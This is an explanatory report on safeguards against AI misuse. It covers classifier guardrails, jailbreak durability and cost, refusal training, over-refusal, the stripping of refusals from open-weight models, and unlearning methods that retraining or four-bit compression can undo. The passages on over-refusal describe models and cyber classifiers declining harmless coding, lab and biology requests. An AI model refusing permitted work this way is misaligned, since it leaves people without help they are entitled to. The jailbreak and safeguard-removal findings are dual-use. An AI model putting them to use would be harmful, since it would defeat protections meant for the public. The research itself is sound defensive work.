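A guardrail that checks every exchange can inconvenience many people even if it rarely makes mistakes. At the 2025 rate of 0.38%, the classifiers would wrongly stop about 3,800 exchanges per million. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a "shadow deployment" alongside the live service. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or about 500 per million. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop.

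Much of that drop came before the new design. The old pair of classifiers, as rebuilt by Cunningham and colleagues for their comparison, refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The final system refuses about a third less than that, but slightly more than the exchange classifier (0.038%) and the cascade (0.036%). The saving in compute is much larger and clearer. The final system uses 3.5% as much compute as the old pair, and Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% when the system guards Claude Opus 4.

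Most flags will be false alarms if real attempts are rare. Suppose that ten exchanges in a million come from people seeking help with a weapon, and that the final system flags all ten. The other 490 of its 500 flags would be on innocent questions, so a flag alone is weak evidence that a user intends harm.

The low rate also applies only to CBRN topics, where Anthropic can draw a fairly clear line. Cybersecurity is harder because defenders and attackers look for software flaws in much the same way. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to block many requests it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger than in any earlier launch. After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks their technique in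 over 99% of cases but also flags more routine coding and debugging.

When the cyber classifiers block a request to Fable 5, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports a result from Anthropic's own benchmark table for the next version, Fable 5.1. It scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, which has identical weights, on Terminal-Bench, a test of tasks at a computer's command line. According to paddo, the cyber safeguards caused the gap on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

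Such settings can improve after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update sent about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Users had been losing access to Fable 5 over everyday matters such as interpreting lab results.

### How long the best safeguards hold

Outside testers have had more success than the participants in Anthropic's bounty program. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports universal jailbreaks in every system the Institute tested. The Institute has studied more than 30 leading models since November 2023. The forbidden information its jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given.

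But the best-defended systems have become much harder to jailbreak. The Institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

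The Institute credits additional layers of protection, including better safety training, real-time monitoring such as Constitutional Classifiers, and faster repair of known jailbreaks. The comparison cannot show how much the classifiers contributed. The Institute also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect fit), so developers can't expect safeguards to improve by themselves as models get better. It attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

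Protection also varies by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the Institute gives jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Classifiers probably explain part of this difference, because developers often build them for one kind of misuse and leave the rest to other safeguards.

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools become common, hours of expert labour will be a less useful measure of protection, because attackers could use computing time instead of skill. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the Institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini.

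For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models in July 2026. It counted an attack as universal if the attack worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It also estimated how many dollars an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal attack, which allows a comparison between companies.

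| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains tested; $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

These figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models, and it deliberately left some attacks out of the test, so its result for the two strongest models is compatible with the Institute's record. Even a cost of $14,000 would not deter a well-funded group. It may deter a casual attacker, who could also switch to a weaker model.

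At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it thinks making any model fully robust is probably impossible. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

### What a bypass shows about the knowledge underneath

A jailbreak is a prompt, so it doesn't change the model's weights. If a guarded model gives a detailed and correct answer after a jailbreak, and neither the prompt nor a tool supplied the knowledge, then the knowledge must already have been in the weights, and the classifiers had suppressed the capability without removing it.

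This inference holds only if the answer is correct, because a model that complies with a request may still give false information. The AI Security Institute warns that the measure behind its 40-fold comparison records only whether the model complied, not whether the information was accurate or usable by a novice. Its finding that jailbroken systems answer nearly as accurately as unguarded ones is therefore better evidence about a model's knowledge than how long a jailbreak takes.

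Some bypasses make the model's answers much worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one jailbreaking method and 32.3% under another. Guessing would score 25%, so an attacker using the second method would get little of the model's scientific ability.

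The model kept its knowledge despite the drop, since the same weights still score 74.2% when the questions arrive normally. But the drop shows that a guardrail can reduce what an attacker gains even when it fails to stop the attack. The size of the drop depends heavily on the method, as the difference between 49% and 32.3% shows, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find methods that reduce accuracy less. The accuracy of the Institute's jailbreaks suggests that such methods already exist.

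A bypass can also expose less than it first appears to. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report led the US government to impose export controls on the model. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The bypass revealed a gap in the safeguards, but didn't show that anyone had reached the advanced abilities they were meant to restrict.

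When a guardrail works, the guarded model's test scores can understate what the underlying model can do. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and released it only to a small group of trusted partners. On tests of skills such as writing exploits, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detected the cyber tasks and sent them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's scores therefore measured its classifiers and Opus 4.8, and the underlying model's abilities showed only in Mythos 5's scores.

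To avoid this problem, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with the classifiers off. The model scored 57.8% on VCT, a virology test, which was the highest result SecureBio had seen. OpenAI also offers vetted cyber defenders a more permissive setting called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of an exploit under the standard safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Testing only the standard version would have greatly understated Astra's ability to write exploits.

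## Refusal training: unwillingness without ignorance

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra itself to refuse harmful requests, and that training remains in effect when the model's classifiers are off. Refusal training falls between a guardrail and removal. It changes the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets the refusals too, without running a separate filter. But it mainly changes which requests the model will answer, and most of the evidence suggests that the knowledge behind the answers stays in the model.

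### How a model learns to refuse

In the simplest version, developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, as Xue, Qi and colleagues describe in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026). Each example makes the model more likely to refuse that request and similar ones, which is useful because no developer can list every harmful question. It also causes over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that, to a model, harmless prompts that look toxic are very similar to toxic ones. During the early and middle phases of training, the chance of refusing even a normal prompt reached about 10%. Xue and colleagues attribute over-refusal to "refusal triggers", wording in the training examples, some of it harmless, that the model learns to associate with refusing.

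OpenAI uses a more elaborate process, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025). In the first stage, a reasoning model receives a prompt together with the company's safety policy on the subject, reasons about the policy and answers. Another model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the remaining reasoning and answers with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model learns to apply the policy without being shown it. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to train the model towards answers that score well.

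The safety score for o3, an OpenAI model released before GPT-5, depended on whether the model correctly refused. This worked well against openly malicious prompts but was unreliable when users hid their intent. In one pair of tests, o3 refused a request that sounded malicious but fully answered another that asked for the same information, so the refusal did not come from ignorance.

With GPT-5, OpenAI changed the score to

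r = h × s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it complies with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fully detailed answer has h = 1 and s = 0.1, and a general overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The detailed answer earns 0.1 and the overview 0.6, so training favours the overview. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The new method gave safer answers to dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and did about as well on malicious ones.

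Under either method, the score depends only on the prompt and the final answer. A model that has learned a dangerous detail but leaves it out gets the same score as a model that never learned it, so the score does not push training to erase the detail.

How much refusal training changes a model's behaviour depends heavily on the method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three small open-weight models in three ways. The first method was plain fine-tuning on example answers. The second added written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful. The third, preference optimisation, used pairs of better and worse answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

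| Version | Complied with harmful prompts | Complied with jailbreak prompts unlike those in training | Refused harmless prompts that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| Example answers | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Examples with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Preference optimisation | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |

Preference optimisation almost eliminated compliance on the first test, but the model still complied with more than a fifth of the unfamiliar jailbreaks and refused about a third of the harmless prompts. Preference optimisation needed different training data, so the comparison is imperfect. Over-refusal isn't inevitable, since Google's Gemma 2 9B, trained on examples with reasoning, refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts, although it complied with 38.6% of the jailbreaks. Nguyen and colleagues caution against treating any of these methods as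 a reliable defence, especially for security-critical uses.

### Refusing and not knowing

Older work fits with Du and colleagues' finding that post-training barely altered how small models store simple facts. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used preference training to make GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, less toxic. They found that capabilities from pretraining were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and they could return the model to its toxic behaviour. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later argued that their account of the mechanism was incomplete, but it also cites several studies in which fine-tuning made only superficial changes to the weights and left most pretrained capabilities intact. Toxic language is very different from expertise in virology, so these experiments are better evidence about how this kind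 of training works than about weapons knowledge.

Models also decline questions because they don't know the answer, and the two kinds of refusal look much alike from the outside. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares them inside the model. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. Each set had one question that was unanswerable (for instance, because it concerned something fictional), one that was unsafe, and two near-copies that a model could properly answer. The researchers then recorded the activations of six models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

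Both kinds of refusal shifted the activations in a similar direction. The similarity peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, where 1 would mean an identical direction. The two kinds differed mainly in the upper layers, where refusals from ignorance aligned with signs of uncertainty and safety refusals with signs of policy. Guessing would identify refusals correctly 50% of the time. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals was right 80–86% of the time on refusals from ignorance, but one trained on refusals from ignorance was right only 58–63% of the time on safety refusals.

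Unwillingness and ignorance are therefore partly separate inside these models, though they share much of the mechanism for refusing. It is less clear whether this would help an auditor with a real hazard, because a question about a fictional object differs from a hard question about a real pathogen that the model never learned about.

### Capability and disposition

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article by Tech Against Terrorism director Adam Hadley, bases its argument about safety testing on the same distinction, which it draws between a model's capability and its disposition. It was published in July 2026 in CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal from West Point. Capability is the model's knowledge and reasoning, which limits how much it could help a terrorist. Disposition is the model's willingness to cooperate, meaning what it agrees to do, for whom and on what pretext. "Willingness"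 here describes a pattern of behaviour and implies nothing about feelings.

Hadley argues for judging models mainly by their guardrails, a term the article uses broadly to include trained refusals. Capability rises with every generation, and Hadley thinks we should assume that all leading models will eventually know enough to help terrorists. Developers can't easily avoid this, because a model that reasons like a chemist with a doctorate will understand explosives. But they can test and improve guardrails between releases. Since a model gives dangerous help only when its guardrails fail, Hadley considers them the fairest basis for judging it.

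To measure models' disposition to refuse, Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each prompt made a harmful request in a single message, with no jailbreak or second attempt. The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned about the request but still supplied the content.

Models complied with 17% of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, though the technical content was the same. The models' knowledge can't have changed between the two versions, so the gap measures only their willingness to help. Compliance also varied by topic. Models refused about 80% of prompts about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security and planning by AI agents. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation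 has listed, so the overall averages could shift as it adds more.

The sample included two open-weight models from which third parties had deliberately removed the safety training. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. This is a serious difficulty for judging models by their guardrails, as Hadley acknowledges. The approach makes sense while the developer controls the model, but once the weights are public, anyone who downloads them can change the model's disposition to refuse, and the capability remains. Hadley therefore wants developers to try removing their own models' guardrails before an open release and to publish the results. If the guardrails can be removed and the capability is high, Hadley suggests that a controlled release, or no release, may be proportionate.

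### The safety gap

A test of this kind needs a measure that covers both capability and disposition. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a project of FAR.AI, propose a simple one:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions the model gets right. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it answers instead of refusing. The safety gap is the difference in either measure between a model without its safeguards and the same model as released.

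Take an invented model that answers 80% of the hazardous-knowledge questions correctly, before and after someone removes its refusals:

| Invented example | Accuracy | Compliance | Effective dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in place | 80% | 5% | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 |
| Refusals removed | 80% | 90% | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 |

The safety gap is 0.72 − 0.04 = 0.68. All of it comes from compliance, since accuracy is the same in both rows. Removing knowledge would lower accuracy instead, and a model with low accuracy would reveal little even if it answered every question.

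Dombrowski and colleagues measured the gap in Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and in the Qwen 2.5 family from 0.5 to 72 billion. To measure compliance, they used a language model to help write new test sets, including 283 questions on biological weapons and 312 on chemical weapons, and an automated grader decided whether each response complied. They measured accuracy in the standard way, which doesn't require the model to write an answer, so a tendency to refuse could not lower its score.

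In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards did not significantly change accuracy, but it greatly increased compliance with dangerous requests. The released models typically complied with fewer than 5% of these requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. The released 70-billion-parameter model was an exception and complied much more often than the other released models. Results were similar in chemistry and for the Qwen models.

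The gap grew with model size. Most of the released models scored below 0.05 at every size, because refusals kept the product of compliance and accuracy low however much the model knew. Without refusals, larger models scored higher because they knew more. At 95% compliance, a rise in accuracy from 55% to 85% takes the product from 0.52 to 0.81. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that testing an open-weight model only with its safeguards intact misrepresents the harm it could do. Government testers apply the same reasoning to closed models. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the UK and US institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards when they compared several of them with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

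The formula is a rough proxy. It multiplies accuracy on harmless questions by compliance on harmful ones, so it overstates the danger if a model is less accurate on the harmful ones, as Dombrowski and colleagues point out. Guessing also inflates the result. A model that knew no biology would still score about 25% on WMDP, and at 90% compliance its effective dangerous capability would be about 0.23. Differences between versions of one model are therefore more informative than the absolute values.

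Multiple-choice accuracy can also fail to reflect damage to a model. One of the researchers' two methods for removing safeguards made answers to harmless open-ended questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with less damage in larger models. The other method barely changed the quality of these answers, so an attacker who wants a compliant model does not necessarily have to accept a worse one.

### How durable refusals are in open-weight models

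In May 2026, Financial Times reporters removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), which reprinted their investigation. The altered model answered questions on subjects the original had refused to discuss, including a question about the lethal dose of a toxin. The creator of the software they used said that it had also removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of that model's release, and that models altered with the software had been downloaded 13 million times.

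The software's creator supplied the download figure, and Dombrowski and colleagues had already found Llama 3.3's refusals unusually weak. But Google did not dispute the basic point, and called this kind of removal "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

Refusal training may be somewhat harder to remove from larger models. Hadley writes in CTC Sentinel that the difficulty increases with model size and that removal can make a model perform worse, though researchers have demonstrated it on Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. In July 2026, nobody outside the developers knew whether removal would be harder on the newest and largest releases. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is too big for a person to run at home, but Hadley considers this a logistical barrier that disappears once a company with enough computers offers an altered version as a service.

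### What refusals still do on hosted models

Refusal training is still useful. Users of a hosted model can't access the weights, so the refusals stay in place, and a person who simply asks for something dangerous will usually not get it. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, tested in July 2026, gave harmless responses to a high share of harmful single-message requests and refused harmless requests about as rarely as any recent model. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as other recent Claude models. Standing safety instructions in the Claude app also improved how harmful requests were handled, so part of the protection there comes from outside the weights.

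These are a developer's tests of its own products, but the Tech Against Terrorism pilot supports the same conclusion. Models complied with only 17% of requests from users who declared a harmful purpose, even though most of the models tested were open-weight. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. A model evidently doesn't have to be closed to refuse well, but hosting matters because it keeps those refusals in place.

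The evidence covers direct requests from people who make little effort. Refusals alone did much worse against the deliberate jailbreaks in Sharma and colleagues' tests. The tests also used prompts that researchers wrote, and nobody has measured how many real attempts refusals have stopped or how many users gave up after the first refusal.

Hosting a model protects its refusals only as long as the company controls further training. As CTC Sentinel recounts, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that a few dollars of fine-tuning could remove the safety behaviour from a hosted commercial model.

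## Unlearning after training

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that refusal training leaves in place. The developer alters a finished model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. If the model has really lost its knowledge of dangerous viruses, a jailbreak gives an attacker little, and no filter has to recognise the request.

Li and colleagues, who built the WMDP benchmark, describe another advantage of unlearning for companies that let customers fine-tune hosted models. The company can apply unlearning after a customer fine-tunes a model, just before it goes into service, to remove any hazardous knowledge the customer added. It can also offer the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved virologists and security researchers.

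*SoK* sorts unlearning methods by what their designers intend. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate the knowledge itself. Most of them build on gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the next word of a text less likely instead of more likely. Suppression-intended methods are meant to make the model behave as if it lacked the knowledge, though it may still encode it. *SoK* classifies RMU, the best-known method for hazardous knowledge, as suppression-intended, although Li and colleagues introduced it as a way to remove such knowledge.

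### How RMU works

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published in 2024, is a fine-tuning method that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. It is designed to leave activations on other text unchanged.

The developer first needs two collections of text, a forget set covering the hazardous subject and a retain set covering what the model should keep. For the biology forget set, Li and colleagues used the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and for cybersecurity they used relevant passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They did not train on the WMDP questions because they wanted training on a limited sample of a field to remove the model's knowledge of the whole field. They prepared retain sets on general biology and computing, but RMU worked better with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because text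 too similar to the forget set tended to reteach the model what it had just lost.

The developer then keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison, chooses one layer (the seventh, in the small model Zephyr-7B) and trains the model to make this total, called the loss, as small as possible:

L = L(forget) + α × L(retain)

L(forget) = average over forget texts of (1/n) Σₜ ‖M(t) − c·u‖²

L(retain) = average over retain texts of (1/n) Σₜ ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

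- t is a token and n is the number of tokens in the text, so each sum divided by n is an average per token.
- M(t) is the list of activations at the chosen layer in the model under training, and M₀(t) is the same list in the frozen copy.
- u is a random direction of length 1, which stays the same throughout. The number c sets how large the target activation is.
- The double bars with the small 2 denote squared distance.
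- α sets how much keeping counts against forgetting. Li and colleagues used 1,200 for Zephyr-7B.

The forget loss is smallest when every token of hazardous text produces the same large, meaningless activation, which later layers have trouble processing, and the retain loss is smallest when the model processes ordinary text exactly as before. Li and colleagues found that the size of the activation mattered but its direction hardly did, so a random direction was good enough. RMU changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

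Li and colleagues tested the result on three open-weight models. They measured general ability with MMLU and with MT-Bench, which grades conversation on a ten-point scale.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
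| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Scores on hazardous questions fell most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing, while scores on general tests barely changed. Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The one that lowered the biology score most, to 43.8%, also cut the MT-Bench score to 1.43, which means the model could hardly hold a conversation.

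Overall MMLU scores drop only slightly, but the losses are larger in subjects close to the target. RMU greatly lowered scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which cover introductory material that students and defenders need. When Li and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of law, accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes such losses to hazardous and harmless texts from the same field activating much the same parts of the model. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

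Li and colleagues also looked for knowledge that RMU might have left behind. Linear probes on the activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated tool that had quickly jailbroken the original Yi-34B got only gibberish from the unlearned version in more than seven hours, though this test used only two questions. But they acknowledge that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and further training restored the cybersecurity score.

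### A test for hidden knowledge

If an unlearned model's score recovers after further training, the training may have uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights, or it may have taught the model the subject again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test that distinguishes between these explanations.

The tester chooses unrelated facts, such as the years in which various events took place, and the developer makes the model unlearn all of them. The tester then splits the facts at random, retrains the model on one part and asks about the rest. Learning the date of one event doesn't help anyone guess the date of another, so if the model can now answer questions about facts it was not shown again, those facts must have remained in the weights.

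Deeb and Roger base this on a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, and the model had learned that date instead. If unlearning really removes the fact, the weights afterwards should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

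Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from pretraining: dates of events, exam subjects from MMLU, and a version of WMDP with fewer overlapping questions. Each retraining run used 628 questions, and 157 others served as the test. Deeb and Roger tried RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set) and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the knowledge it was meant to keep. The result is a recovery rate:

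recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both accuracies are for the facts left out of the retraining. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. Guessing inflates this figure a little. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a model with no knowledge left would still score about 25%, a recovery rate of 36%. But 88% is far above that, so the methods had hidden most of the knowledge rather than removing it.

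Gradient difference is meant to remove knowledge and RMU to suppress it, yet both left most of it in place, so the designers' intention is a poor guide to the outcome. The effort to protect other knowledge doesn't explain the failure either. On the dates, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the knowledge to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

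The researchers also checked the retraining test. They took a model that had never seen any of the made-up birthdays and retrained it on some of them. It reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the others, so the retraining was not teaching the missing answers. In another check, they trained only the second half of a model's layers to hide birthdays that they knew were still present in the first half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

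The results were more favourable to unlearning when Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it forget them. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though still high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. Benchmarks such as TOFU use invented facts that a model learns by fine-tuning, so a method may look more thorough on these benchmarks than it would on virology learned in pretraining.

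The test can expose hidden knowledge, but it cannot prove that knowledge was removed, because a method might hide each fact separately, so that retraining on some facts doesn't recover the others. The test also works only for separate facts. Deeb and Roger see no easy way to apply it to a skill such as coding, so much of what makes a model useful for cyberattacks goes untested.

### How little retraining restores the knowledge

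In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared more unlearning methods and more attacks. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn the biology that WMDP covers, then tried to recover that knowledge with five kinds of prompt-based attack and six kinds of tampering, meaning changes to the model's activations or weights. The table gives WMDP biology scores before and after the most successful attack of each type.

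| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt-based attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
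| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

Prompts alone recovered between 1 and 14 percentage points. Tampering recovered more than 30 points for seven of the eight methods, and fully restored the original score for Erasure of Language Memory. With the eighth method, Tamper Attack Resistance, the score stayed at 36%, but the treated model struggled to write fluently, so few people would find it useful.

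Tamper resistance is measured by how much further training it takes to undo a safeguard, and these safeguards took very little. Every retraining attack used at most 16 steps (single updates of the weights) and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, one step raised the score by more than 25 points. Che and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge as cleanly as Deeb and Roger's. Still, 128 examples seem far too few to teach a model a field of biology, so most of the knowledge that returned was probably already in the model.

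All of these results come from one model of modest size. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026) similarly found that, with enough tuning of the retraining, none of the several well-known unlearning methods it tested prevented a model from relearning the WMDP biology material.

Che and colleagues' results are also useful for closed models, because they suggest that a company can retrain its own model to get a cautious estimate of how much capability undiscovered jailbreaks might recover. They tested 65 versions of the unlearned model, saved at different stages of training. Retraining recovered at least as much capability as the best of five prompt-based attacks on 64 of them. The UK AI Security Institute supplied further attacks and kept their details from most of the research team. Retraining did at least as well as these on 60 of the 65 versions.

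### Compression to four bits

Unlearned knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. Developers and users often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, usually by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software rounds every weight to the nearest one available. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the rounding rule as

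Q(w) = Δ × Round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

where w is a weight, N is the number of bits, max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the group and Δ is the gap between neighbouring values. If the largest weight is 1, the gap is 0.125 with four bits and about 0.008 with eight. Suppose unlearning has moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.51. Four-bit rounding puts it back at 0.50, exactly where the original model's weight would land. Eight-bit rounding gives about 0.508, so most of the change survives.

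Unlearning methods usually make very small changes to a model's weights to protect the rest of the model, and rounding the weights to compress the model can erase these changes. Zhang and colleagues found that methods designed to protect general ability left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in place, and that this rose to 83% after compression to four bits. The models had learned this knowledge through fine-tuning on news articles and the Harry Potter books.

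The effect seems to be smaller for hazardous knowledge. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used gradient ascent to lower Llama 3.1 8B's score on WMDP biology from 76.3% to 26.0%, and four-bit compression raised it to 31.0%. The largest rebound in their WMDP results was 13.3 points, for a different method tested with Qwen-3-8B on cybersecurity questions. Some methods showed no rebound, but two that held steady on Llama's biology questions had damaged the whole model, cutting its MMLU score from 60.3% to 29.5% and 20.0%.

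Sadhu and colleagues propose a remedy called MANSU. It first finds the layers that contribute most to the model's answers on the hazardous subject. It then changes weights only in those layers, and leaves alone the ones that matter most for other knowledge. Finally, it enlarges any change that four-bit rounding would otherwise erase. With MANSU, Llama's biology score fell to 43.0%, and compression lowered it to 39.0%. Its MMLU score stayed at 57.3%.

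The forgetting lasted through compression, but it was only partial. A score of 39.0% is still well above chance, and Qwen-3-8B scored 58.1% after the same treatment, down from 80.3%. Sadhu and colleagues tested hazardous knowledge only with multiple-choice questions, have not confirmed that the method works on models with more than 8 billion weights, and do not present it as a complete solution. Compression is also a much easier test than retraining, because rounding the weights is not meant to recover lost knowledge.

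Part of the problem may be a flaw in common software. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, examined seven public code collections for unlearning. Five of them, when run on a single processor, store the weights during training in a 16-bit format too coarse to register most of the small updates. In the two most widely used, 83–95% of the weights never changed. The changes that did register were concentrated in weights near zero, where some kinds of four-bit compression erase them.

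Yuan and Yuan changed only how the software rounds after each update, so that small changes add up instead of vanishing. In a test on news articles, a score for word-for-word recall after compression fell from 30.2 to 0.09 out of 100. Those models had been trained until they forgot too much, which makes the result look better than it should. At a more reasonable stopping point, compression raised the score by about 2 points with the new rounding and 25 with the old.

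*KUDA* (2026) also reports that its unlearning of WMDP material survived four-bit compression, and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports the same for news and books. The compression failure therefore looks like an engineering problem that developers can largely fix. The results on retraining are much less encouraging.

### Where unlearning still helps

The case for unlearning is strongest for hosted models, where users can send prompts but can't access the weights. In Che and colleagues' tests, under the best prompt-based attack, the original model scored 75% and the one treated with Representation Rerouting scored 28%. The treated model could still hold a conversation about as well as before. A jailbreak that gets past the other safeguards may therefore yield little more than guesses, even if the knowledge is still in the weights.

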